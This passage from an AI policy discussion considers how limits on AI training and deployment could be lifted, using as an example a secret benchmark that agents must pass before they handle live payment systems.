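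The conditions for ending a limit might be easier to write for deployment than for training. Finke points out that a fixed end date is easy to check but gives little evidence that the danger has passed. Companies can also use the wait to prepare to rush ahead. A training limit has to stay until people agree that much more capable AI would be safe, and experts are far from agreeing on how to tell. A rule that keeps AI agents away from live payment systems could end once the agents passed a set test, such as handling a million simulated payments with fewer serious errors than the staff who do the job now. Members would still have to keep the test cases secret, because companies could otherwise train their agents to pass that test and little else.
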